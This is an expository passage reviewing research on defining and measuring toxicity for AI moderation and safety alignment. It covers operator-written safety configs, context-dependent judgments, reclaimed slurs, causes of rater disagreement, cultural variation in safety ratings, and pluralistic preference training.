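A chatbot can receive a rule in the same way. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) puts a "safety config", which describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not write, into the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. In one example, a game developer allows slurs, threats and graphic fights but no severed limbs. In another, a publisher in the Arab world wants no alcohol in its books. When asked for a story about somebody who opens a bar, the trained model had the heroine serve juice, coffee and tea.

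Training again relies on contradiction. Zhang and colleagues sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence. A config can allow any subset of these, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and ten templates turn them into 2,560 different texts. For each request and config they generated several answers and gave each an error score:

error = α × (allowed risks in the answer) + β × (prohibited risks) + γ if the answer avoids the request,

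with α < γ < β. Take α = 0.1, γ = 1 and β = 3, and suppose that someone asks for a battle scene. If the config allows violence, a violent scene has an error of 0.1 and a refusal has an error of 1, so the scene is the better answer. If the config prohibits violence, the scene's error is 3 and the refusal is better. DPO then trains the model on such pairs, with the config included, so the same two answers can appear in opposite order under different rules. Ordinary preference training, as described earlier, has no place for the rule and would have to choose one order for everybody.

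Zhang and colleagues score the result by multiplying each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it complies with the config and −1 if it does not, then taking the average. A refusal counts as 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the score rose from 0.18 with the config alone to 0.41 after training. On configs involving categories held back from training, it rose from 0.09 to 0.29. They also had people judge answers to 200 requests under five configs written by specialists. The trained model's answers were helpful and within the rules for 77% of requests, and helpful but against the rules for 8%.

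On the automatic test with familiar categories, training raised the share of helpful answers within the rules from 24% to 52%, but it also raised the share of answers that broke the rules from 2.0% to 5.2%. The score obscures this increase in violations because it gives one violation the same weight as one good answer. If all helpful answers are equally helpful, an operator who considers a violation more than about nine times as important as a good answer should prefer the untrained model. A children's tutoring service would probably mind the added violations, though a game developer might not.

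In Zhang and colleagues' approach, an authorised person in the client company submits a config, the model's provider reviews it and may change it, and ordinary users never have access to the setting.

### Whether the rule contains the dispute

A critic can accept all of this and still object that a written definition only moves the disagreement to the meaning of its words. The narrow rule prohibits language that dehumanises, and people who disagree about toxicity may also disagree about what counts as dehumanising. One reader may see "People of that religion are sheep" as a comparison with animals, while another sees a stock phrase for people who follow a leader. The "and" in the rule is precise, but the conditions it joins are not. If readers disagree about whether x dehumanises, t(x, c, r, p) still varies with r after everyone has accepted the same p.

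Khurana and colleagues could not tell whether "humiliate", which appears in some definitions, means discrimination, insult or something else. They also note that "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence, despite the difference in severity. Even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently.

The usual reply is that a good rule explains such words. Its author can specify that comparisons with vermin or disease count as dehumanising, and that "sheep" does not when it means "followers". The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests how much this helps. Given a short definition of hate speech, two raters of the same post disagreed 27.5% of the time. Given detailed guidelines, they disagreed 6.3% of the time. The guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement without requiring anyone to change their mind about hate speech. Precedents can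 resolve some of the rest. When CaseLaw finds no similar case, a moderator decides, and that decision can later enter the library.

I think a deeper version of the objection still holds. Someone has to decide that "sheep" is acceptable, and members of the religion may disagree.

Defenders of written rules claim that the rules make disagreement manageable, because people who lose an argument over a published rule at least know what was decided and which sentence to contest.

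CoPE's method for finding ambiguous wording does not remove this difficulty either. It flags a word when paraphrasing it changes the labels that a single labelling system gives. If that system always applies "dehumanise" in the same sense, both versions of the policy will produce the same labels, even if the communities concerned strongly disagree about what the word means.

A model may not follow every rule this well. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained only on policies that people can apply with an agreement of at least 0.9, and they left out criteria that depend on an author's intention or on facts outside the text. Their accuracy figures therefore provide little evidence about rules that need such criteria, including some ordinary ones. For example, a forum can write in one line that members of a group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves, but a model that receives only the rule and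 the comment cannot tell whether the exception applies.

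## The case for judging speech only in its context

People who want to judge speech only in its context think that toxicity is a property of an exchange between people rather than of a text. They think toxic language in general is like a reclaimed slur, in that nobody can judge it without knowing who is speaking to whom. Someone can use the same words to insult a stranger, tease a friend, quote an abuser or show solidarity.

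*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) gives an example from Twitter. The tweet "Yeah. Those damn victims...they're the worst!" was aimed at a trustee of Penn State University, but on its own it looks like an attack on victims. It was a reply to news that the trustee was "not 'totally out' of sympathy" for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of child sexual abuse.

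### The contextual stress framework

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) turn this view into a definition in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. Under their contextual stress framework, which they have since revised, an event is toxic if an audience perceives it as breaking relevant moral or social norms and feels stress as a result. Both conditions are necessary. A profane message in Chinese is not toxic to a recipient who can't read Chinese, whatever the sender intended. A doctor's bad news is not toxic either, because it causes stress but breaks no norm. A flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the speaker meant it kindly.

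The framework describes an event, for one member of the audience, as e = (x, C, a), where x is the message, C the context and a the person. Context includes the surrounding conversation, the platform and people's roles on it, their intentions and shared knowledge, their culture, and their past relationship. Two quantities between 0 and 1 then describe the person's reaction. The first, ν(e), is how strongly the person perceives a broken norm, and the second, σ(e), is how much stress the message causes. The toxicity of the event for that person is

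τ(e) = g(ν(e), σ(e)).

Berezin and colleagues allow any function g that never falls when either quantity rises and is zero when either quantity is zero. The product of the two quantities meets these conditions, and so does the smaller of the two. For a whole audience, toxicity can be a weighted average of the individual values.

An old friend who hears "You Scots never buy a round" might perceive a violation of 0.2 and feel stress of 0.1, while a new employee who hears it from her manager might perceive 0.8 and feel 0.5. Multiplying violation by stress gives 0.02 for the friend and 0.40 for the employee. If both hear the remark, its toxicity is 0.21 with equal weights and about 0.32 if the employee has 80% of the weight. Someone has to choose these weights, just as someone has to choose the jury's makeup in jury learning.

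Berezin and colleagues consider a classifier inadequate if it still predicts one label for the text, even when its input includes the whole conversation. They would keep existing classifiers, but only to estimate ν in an assumed context. Estimating σ requires evidence about the people who received the message, which a hired rater cannot provide. Stress hormones are the most accurate measure but the least practical. Heart rate is easier to record, sometimes with a smartwatch, and a platform can look for changes of tone, escalation or withdrawal in the replies. It is hard to show that the message caused these changes, since someone may leave a discussion for an unrelated reason.

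If speech must cause stress to count as toxic, a threat would score low when the recipient gets threats every day, since they may hardly react to another one. The opposite problem arises when a civil criticism of a religion distresses a believer who thinks such criticism breaks a norm. Berezin and colleagues can answer this second problem because they separate measurement from enforcement. A platform may record that the criticism was toxic to some readers and still leave it up. That separation doesn't help with the threat, because the measurement itself misses the harm.

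They propose five kinds of test for a system built on the framework:

- If the words stay the same and the context changes their meaning, the score should change.
- If a coded insult replaces an open one and does the same harm, the score should stay about the same.
- If the tester withholds context, the system should become less certain or decline to answer.
- If the evidence of stress varies, the system should use it without mistaking controversy or coordinated complaints for stress.
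- If only the platform's rules change, the platform's response may change but the measured toxicity should not.

Berezin and colleagues report no experiment, so the framework remains a proposal. Older experiments do support its more modest premise that context changes people's judgments.

### Comments with and without their conversation

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. Only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The two groups' combined labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic, and the other group labeled the remaining four toxic.

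A year later, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found almost the same rate in 10,000 news comments. Showing raters the previous comment changed the label, toxic or non-toxic, of 5.3% of them. The share of raters who called a comment toxic changed much more often, falling for 24.3% of comments and rising for 9.6%.

These last two figures probably overstate the effect of context. Ten people rated each comment without context, but only five rated it with context, and five raters cannot produce a share of 0.1. If each rater had a 10% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without context, moving from ten raters to five would lower the share 41% of the time and raise it 32% of the time by chance alone.

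The largest effect appeared on Twitter, where Menini and colleagues had the same pool of crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding conversation and, about three months later, without it. The workers labeled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it. At least 672 labels (8.4%) changed, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The number of tweets labeled abusive fell by 42% when workers saw one earlier tweet and by 56% when they saw more than five. Much of the difference involved swearing. The correlation between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

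Whether context makes comments look more or less toxic seems to depend on the conversations. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia experiment, but in that experiment context mostly made comments look more toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic, and attributed this to the positive or neutral tone of most of the conversations. For example, swearing looks less toxic when the context shows that the speakers are friends, but "Great argument!" looks more toxic when it follows a comment that calls somebody stupid.

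Nine of the 16 Wikipedia comments that raters called toxic in context had passed as harmless without it. A defender of one shared definition could cite the roughly 95% of labels on Wikipedia and news comments that stayed the same, but most comments are harmless with or without context, so that figure mostly reflects the harmless ones. The previous comment is also only a small part of the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing more of the discussion, but their workers tended to ignore it.

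The same rarity explains why context has seemed not to help classifiers. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the previous comment and found no evidence that any of them helped. Xenos and colleagues put the previous comment in front of the one being scored by Perspective. Perspective's errors became clearly smaller only on comments where context had changed the share of raters who called the comment toxic by at least 0.2, so an average over all comments hides the improvement.

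### What group members make of reclaimed slurs

Readers may learn nothing about the speaker from the previous comment, and the speaker matters most when the word is a reclaimed slur. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied a slur for gay men (the f-word), one for Black people (the n-word) and one for women (the b-word). They recruited 21 people through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each participant chose a slur that their own community has reclaimed and labelled 100 posts containing it.

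Participants said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether it expressed pride or camaraderie. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

| Slur | Agreement, author in group | Agreement, author outside | Gap to Perspective, author in group | Gap to Perspective, author outside |
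|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The gap is the average difference between the share of participants who would report a post and the score Perspective gives that post for identity attacks.

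Agreement was low even though participants were asked to assume the author belonged to a particular group, so knowing the author's group is not enough to decide whether a post is acceptable. Participants still lacked the rest of the context and sometimes made different guesses about it. One took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. People can also disagree about who counts as part of the group. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word because they thought it belonged to cisgender gay men.

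Participants may have largely agreed that outsiders should not use the n-word, despite the alpha of −0.06. Alpha can be close to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post. If 95% of all answers were "report", two people answering independently would agree about 90% of the time, but alpha would be about zero. Nobody can tell from this study whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders, because each group labelled only its own slur.

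Perspective's scores for the n-word were much closer to the participants' judgments of outsiders than to their judgments of group members. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. For the f-word, the scores were about equally far from both sets of judgments, and for the b-word they were slightly closer to the judgments of group members. Chance and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities, which Perspective's critics say they are not, so the exact gaps deserve less weight than the contrast between the slurs. Some errors are clear regardless. One post used the f-word in its British sense, for cigarettes, and Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of participants who would have reported it.

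The few participants all came from networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that they represent their communities. But even a small sample is enough to show that members of the same group may give different answers.

### Reasoning about a thread

A model given the whole conversation may still miss what a comment implies. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a dataset for testing this, made up of Reddit threads in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch, many of them about major events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 comments for training. Three fluent speakers of each language labelled the nearly 3,000 test comments, reading each one in its thread.

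The annotators first decided whether a comment might be toxic, whether it argued against the previous comment, and whether only its wording was offensive. If the comment implied something toxic, they wrote the implication in a sentence. They then recorded which person or group the implication was about, whether it concerned their circumstances, nature or behaviour, and whether it referred to the past, present or future. Finally, they estimated how strongly the author believed the implication and wanted it to be true, and whether the public or an expert would believe it. A threat, for example, implies future harm that the author intends.

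In one thread about Ukrainians who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw, a user asks what right a foreigner has to tell another country how to run itself. The annotation records the implication that Ukrainian refugees in Poland are behaving badly compared with Polish citizens. A reader who saw only the question, which doesn't mention Ukrainians, could not have known this.

GPT-4o, without training on the dataset, classified comments as toxic or not with an average F1 of 0.77. XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels, reached 0.67, and random guessing in proportion to the labels would give 0.50. Identifying what a comment implied was harder. Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments in which all three annotators had found an implication. GPT-4o's structured description of the implication was identical to an annotator's for 10 comments and nearly the same for 13. It found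 no implication in 14 and gave a different one for the other 10.

Newer models may well do better. The test may also have been too easy for GPT-4o, because the researchers used that model to select threads that contained toxicity, which excluded any thread whose toxicity it missed completely. Both models always received the thread, so their scores do not show how much the thread helped.

### When the context is missing

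A platform has access to the thread around a comment, but a model often has no information about who is speaking. A platform could ask its users about their race, religion and sexuality, or guess from what they post. Either way, the resulting record would endanger the people whom an exception for reclaimed slurs should protect. In a country that punishes homosexuality, for example, a leak could expose a gay teenager to punishment, which is a greater harm than having a joke deleted. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even if it made moderation more accurate, because it supports surveillance.

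The contextual stress framework could require still more personal data, including people's relationships and emotional reactions. Berezin and colleagues warn that others could misuse the framework to justify intrusive surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible and inferring protected characteristics or psychological states only when necessary and justified.

One reply is that a system can flag missing context. For a slur from an unknown author, it could output "acceptable within the group, abusive from outside" and leave the decision to a moderator. To do this, it has to predict when context would matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much raters' judgment would change once they saw the previous comment. The 250 comments they picked with it from a collection of two million included clearly more context-sensitive ones than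 a random 250 did. In early trials, giving the model the previous comment as well did not improve its predictions. A system can therefore sometimes detect that a comment needs context without having that context.

Referring posts to human moderators is difficult at scale. At Perspective's peak, referring 5% of its requests to people would have meant 25 million decisions a day. The moderators might have no more information about the speaker than the model had, and the platform would still have to decide whether to show the post while it waited for their answer.

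Another reply is that chatbots and platforms can ask for the context. A chatbot can ask whether the insult a user wants is for a character in a novel or for a neighbour. A platform can ask an author whether a post is a quotation, or ask the recipient whether it was welcome. These questions are about how someone is using the words, and the answers are usually less dangerous to store than a record of someone's sexuality. Asking is less useful when the rule depends on the speaker's identity, because the platform then has to request the information that puts the speaker at risk.

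### When the context is false

People can also lie when a system asks them for context. An abuser can claim to belong to the targeted group, to be quoting someone or to be writing fiction. Two accounts can stage a friendly exchange so that a system that considers the whole thread classifies an insult as a joke. Evidence about the audience can be faked too, since people can organise to report a post that did not distress them. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees described mass reporting as an effective defence against abusive accounts, but it can also silence someone who has done nothing wrong. Berezin and colleagues want systems to distinguish coordinated reports from stress, but do not say how.

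A small calculation shows what this means for a system that relies on claims about context. Let q be the probability that a claim is true, and suppose that leaving up an abusive post does k times as much harm as deleting an innocent one. Accepting the claim is then the better choice only if

q > k / (1 + k).

With k = 4, the claim must be more than 80% likely to be true. Suppose 100 people who post a slur say they belong to the group it targets, and 90 are telling the truth. The system should accept the claim. If 50 abusers then learn that the claim works and make it falsely, only 90 of 150 claims are true, or 60%, and the system should stop accepting it from anyone, including the 90 honest people. A test on data from before the abusers learned this would not have revealed the problem.

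For a credible death threat, k might be 99 or more, so a claim about context would have to be more than 99% likely to be true for a system to accept it. Hardly any unverified claim is that reliable, so the system can reasonably ignore such claims for the worst texts. For milder language, where k is small, it can accept them more often.

Context that the speaker does not control is better evidence than the speaker's own claims. Examples are what other people wrote earlier in the thread, how two accounts have treated each other over several years, and what the operator says a forum is for. But a history of who is friends with whom is sensitive personal data, and to verify that someone belongs to a group, a platform would need the same records that raise the privacy objection.

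## Is disagreement about toxicity error or a difference in values?

Two people can read the same comment in the same thread, under the same rule, and disagree about whether it is toxic. If one of them misread it, a second reading will resolve the disagreement, and a developer who keeps a single label loses nothing. If the rule was vague, its author can reword it. But if the two raters want different things from a forum, neither more careful reading nor clearer wording will make them agree, and a developer who keeps one label favors one rater's values over the other's.

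### Three sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: mistakes in carrying out the task, an unclear policy, and different values. Raters could disagree about the remark "You Scots never buy a round" for any of these reasons. One rater might label the angry reply below it by mistake. Another might not know whether a ban on "attacks on a nationality" covers jokes. Two raters who understand the ban might still disagree about whether the remark attacks anybody, because only one of them thinks national stereotypes do harm.

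A majority vote treats all three cases the same way. A developer who wants to treat them differently has to tell them apart, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear rule is often hard to distinguish from different values. For example, a policy that asks a model to encourage freedom and equality is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose whose idea of equality to use.

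If disagreement falls when a rule is clarified, it was not necessarily error. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but raters who follow guidelines put their own opinions aside, so some of the disagreement that disappeared may have been about values.

### Inferring a rater's rule from labels

To find out why raters disagree, Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's rule from the labels alone, using what they call an annotator policy model. Asking raters to explain their decisions makes labelling slower and more expensive, and psychologists have long known that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

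A language model first lists the things in a dataset that bear on safety, such as weapons or drugs, and near-duplicates are merged. For one dataset, this left 483 concepts. Each text then becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which concepts it contains. The concepts are meant to be factual, so "mentions a weapon" is on the list, but "glorifies violence" would not belong there because raters could disagree about it.

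A simple model, fitted separately for each rater, then predicts that rater's labels from the concepts. One version learns rules of the form "unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D)" and labels a text safe if no rule applies. Two raters can be compared by listing the rules that appear in only one rater's model.

The researchers first tested the method on language models, whose instructions they could control. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected this difference. The results were weaker with ordinary instructions. The paper's summary gives an accuracy above 80%, but the rule-based version exceeded that for only two of five language models on one dataset and for none on the other. On the second dataset, the rules caught only about 50% to 60% of the texts each model had called unsafe.

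They then turned to people, using the smaller part of DICES, in which 123 raters judged each of 350 chatbot conversations and safety experts supplied reference labels. Three patterns set some raters apart from the experts:

- They called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the chatbot's reply was harmless.
- They objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user.
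- They objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The researchers classify the first pattern as a mistake because the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They attribute the other two to an unclear policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

A majority vote would have hidden these useful discoveries. The method found the patterns, but people decided which source of disagreement each belonged to. The first decision was easy because the task had a stated target. The second is debatable, because a rater who thinks a chatbot should contradict a racist may have understood the instructions and be holding the chatbot to a higher standard. Oesterling and colleagues concede that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

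They also looked for differences in values by fitting a model to each demographic group's majority label. Millennials, unlike older raters, objected when a chatbot responded kindly to a user who claimed the Earth was flat and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Raters with a college degree objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, while raters with no more than a high school education did not. Each example is a single conversation, which is weak evidence about a generation or level of education, and the researchers make no causal claim.

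The method also can't express values that count in favor of allowing a text, because a rule can only make a text less safe. If a group wants to permit its own reclaimed slur, that preference would appear only as the lack of a rule that other groups have.

### Raters' beliefs and where they draw the line

Sap and colleagues measured raters' beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), the best-known early evidence that values affect toxicity ratings. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Random mistakes would not correlate with raters' beliefs in this way.

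The result shows that some disagreement about toxicity is systematic, partly because of prejudice. This is a problem for the view that a model should represent every difference in values.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked for differences in values without any information about the raters. In the HateXplain dataset, three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, raters disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers take this as a sign that people agree a post is bad but draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

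The concentration is modest, since an even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give each pair about a third of the disputes. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one rater chose "normal", so most disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all. Muhumuza and colleagues also report that raters disagreed about 68% of offensive posts, compared with 51% of hateful ones and 36% of normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle category, so a careless rater can mistake an offensive post for either a normal or a hateful one, and such errors could produce the same ordering.

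A better test uses the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. Jaccard similarity is the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. If one rater highlights four words, and the other highlights three of these and one more, the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. When raters split between hate speech and offensive, the average similarity was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, which is not a significant difference. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

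When raters highlight the same words but choose different labels, careless reading is a less likely explanation, though nearly everyone would highlight the slur in a short post with only one. This pattern can't show whether raters differ in their values or in how they understand "hate speech", because two raters with identical values would also produce it if they understood the term differently. With three raters per post and no information about them, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell a cultural difference from a personal one, or either from an occasional mistake.

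### How much culture explains

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets that record who the raters are. They followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched major conferences for papers on culture, datasets and safety. Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records reported both where raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. Presumably many of the other records were not datasets of ratings, so the fraction exaggerates how often datasets omit these details, but eight is still few for a whole field.

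DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of AI-generated images, and PRISM and DICES contain ratings of chatbots' answers. Raters judged hate speech in NLPositionality, offensive language in D3, toxicity in CREHate and the severity of harmful topics in the Severity dataset.

To represent culture, the researchers used a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The map groups countries with similar values and histories into zones. Guatemala and the Philippines, for example, are both in the Latin America zone.

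The researchers then fitted a multilevel model, which separates the strictness of raters from the severity of what they rate:

rating of item j by rater i = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + noise.

Here β₀ is the average rating, uᵢ is how much stricter than average the rater is, and vⱼ is how much worse than average the item is. On a scale from 0 to 4 with an average of 1.5, a rater who is stricter than most by 0.5 should give a mild item, with v = −0.8, a rating of about 1.2. (For yes-or-no ratings, the sum gives the log odds of "unsafe" instead.)

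The next step is to add terms to the model for the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, or for the rater's cultural zone. If these terms explain some of the differences in strictness between raters, the variance of u falls. For example, if it falls from 1.00 to 0.95 when cultural zones are added, the zones account for 5% of those differences.

| Dataset | Variance between raters explained by demographics | Variance between raters explained by cultural zone | Items unsafe for one culture only |
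|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4%* | 18.4% | no estimate |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | no estimate |
| DICES | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5%* | 1.7%* | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4%* | 11.1% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% (2 of 66) |

Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. NLPositionality could hardly have shown an effect, because 97% of its raters came from a single zone. Culture therefore explains some variation in ratings that age, gender and ethnicity do not.

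Demographics explained only 5.25% of the variance between raters on average, however, and cultural zone explained 5.08%. About nine tenths of the variance was among people who shared both a zone and a demographic profile. The average for cultural zone falls to 3.2% without the CulturalFrames dataset. Raters from each culture judged a different set of images in that dataset, so differences between zones may partly reflect differences between the images.

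These percentages can understate the role of culture because the model assumes that a zone has the same effect on every item. If raters in one zone object more than others to mockery of religion and less to swearing, the two differences could cancel out across a mixed set of comments. The zone would then explain none of the variation in overall strictness, even though its raters disagreed with everyone else on half the items.

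### Items that only one culture calls unsafe

The last column of the table therefore matters more to someone labeling particular texts. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants along its two axes and looked for items that raters in only one quadrant consider unsafe. A developer who left out those raters would treat such items as safe.

For each item and quadrant they estimated H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The score for quadrant q is

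S = H(q) × (1 − H(q′)) × (1 − H(q″)) × …,

with one factor for every other quadrant that has at least three raters and some demographic variety. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

One comment in D3 calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will need to wise up. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant called the comment harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. With a uniform prior, H is 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so S is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

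In most of the datasets, about 10% of all items with enough ratings, both safe and unsafe, passed the test. In DIVE, DICES and D3, raters from the traditional, survival quadrant accounted for 481 of the 738 sensitive items, so leaving out these raters would have missed more sensitive items than leaving out any other group.

Some of the 10% is probably due to chance. Suppose two quadrants have eight and five raters, as in the example, and every rater has the same 40% chance of calling an item unsafe. The formula would flag about 20% of such items even though there is no cultural difference. If each rater's chance were 20%, it would flag about 5%. Saakyan and colleagues report that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the overall rate to about 3%, and they call their results a rough estimate. A developer who worries mainly about missed harms might still prefer the lower threshold.

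Recruiting raters from every quadrant is expensive, so the researchers tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, to predict each quadrant's verdict, and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters in that quadrant would. On DICES and CREHate, all four models did better than a program that always answers "unsafe". They did not do so consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, and for two of those quadrants every model did about as well as that program or worse.

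Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models should not replace raters from different cultures but can help choose which items those raters see. The evidence that models can help in this way is slight. On a set where half the items were culturally sensitive and half were unanimously rated safe, the better model reached an F1 of 0.72, while always answering "sensitive" would score 0.67. The models in both tests were small. The largest current models may do better, but a developer would need human ratings from each culture to find out.

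### Whether individual raters are consistent

If most of the variation in ratings lies within groups, it could still be noise. One check is whether a person's earlier ratings predict their later ones, as they should if the person applies a stable standard rather than answering carelessly.

PluriHarms allows this test because Li and colleagues had the same 100 people, all in the United States, score each of its 150 requests from 0 to 100. To find requests that divide people, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from benign to plainly harmful, and selected mostly borderline ones. One selected request asks which objects academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

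The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 a set of 100 rated requests and asked it to predict ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 25.4 points when the examples showed everyone's average ratings, and by 19.6 points when they showed the ratings of the person whose judgments it was predicting. Other models improved in the same way. A good part of the disagreement that looks like noise in the average therefore comes from individuals judging in their own consistent ways.

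People can judge consistently for reasons other than their values. Some avoid the top of any scale, for example, and a model can learn that habit from examples too. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write a short description of each person's values from their ratings, then predict ratings from the description alone. This reduced the error only from 26.0 to 23.3 points, about half the improvement that the raw examples gave. The rest of that improvement may come from habits in using the scale or from values that the descriptions missed.

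Whether liberals or conservatives judge toxicity more strictly seems to depend on what they are judging. When people rated requests to an AI system on a wide range of subjects, those who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. By contrast, Sap and colleagues had found that conservatives were more tolerant of anti-Black posts.

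### Does keeping every rating make a model less toxic?

Methods that model individual raters preserve disagreement in a classifier's output. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether preserving disagreement in the training data changes what a chatbot writes. It reports that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and concludes that inclusive methods make models safer.

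Researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety training had written to prompts about gender. For each answer, they used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that it was toxic. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, or about three per answer. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Country, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although politics and ethnicity did affect how emotionally aware people found the answers.

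The researchers turned the ratings into five training sets and used DPO to train seven models on each. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all were versions without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini then scored their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven models, the scores fell by these amounts compared with no training:

| Training data | Fall in toxicity score |
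|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The 53% comes from dividing 0.242 by 0.158. One explanation is that minority ratings carry information about harm that a majority vote discards. Another is that keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many judgments to learn from. Ali and colleagues don't report a comparison using equal numbers of ratings, which would distinguish these explanations. The problem is worse in the last row, because raters disagreed to some degree about 85% of the answers and few remained after those were removed.

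Averaging the ratings (second row) achieved nearly all of the improvement over majority voting, and its result did not differ significantly from that of keeping every rating. Like majority voting, averaging leaves one label per answer and discards the individual ratings. The gain therefore requires neither three times the data nor a record of who dissented.

Majority voting was also an unusually weak alternative here. Three raters choosing from five options may well all choose differently, and two raters who disagree always tie. The researchers broke ties at random, so if the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, the "majority" label is one of these picked by chance, while the average is 3.3, which rounds to 3. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater. With three raters and a yes-or-no question there would be no ties, and the gap between majority voting and averaging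 might be much smaller.

Averaging preserves information about how strongly people felt. The researchers' comparison of rating scales also suggests that this information helps reduce toxicity. With every rating kept, a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the same ratings were converted to "agree" or "disagree".

The scoring also raises doubt about whether the method respects minority views. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by one definition of toxicity, which covers rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the scores 85% of the time on average, but this shows only that the scores are reasonable by that definition. A lower toxicity score does not mean that the people whom a majority vote would have overruled prefer the new answers. Some of them were more lenient than the majority, and their ratings would have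 pushed the model toward answers with higher scores.

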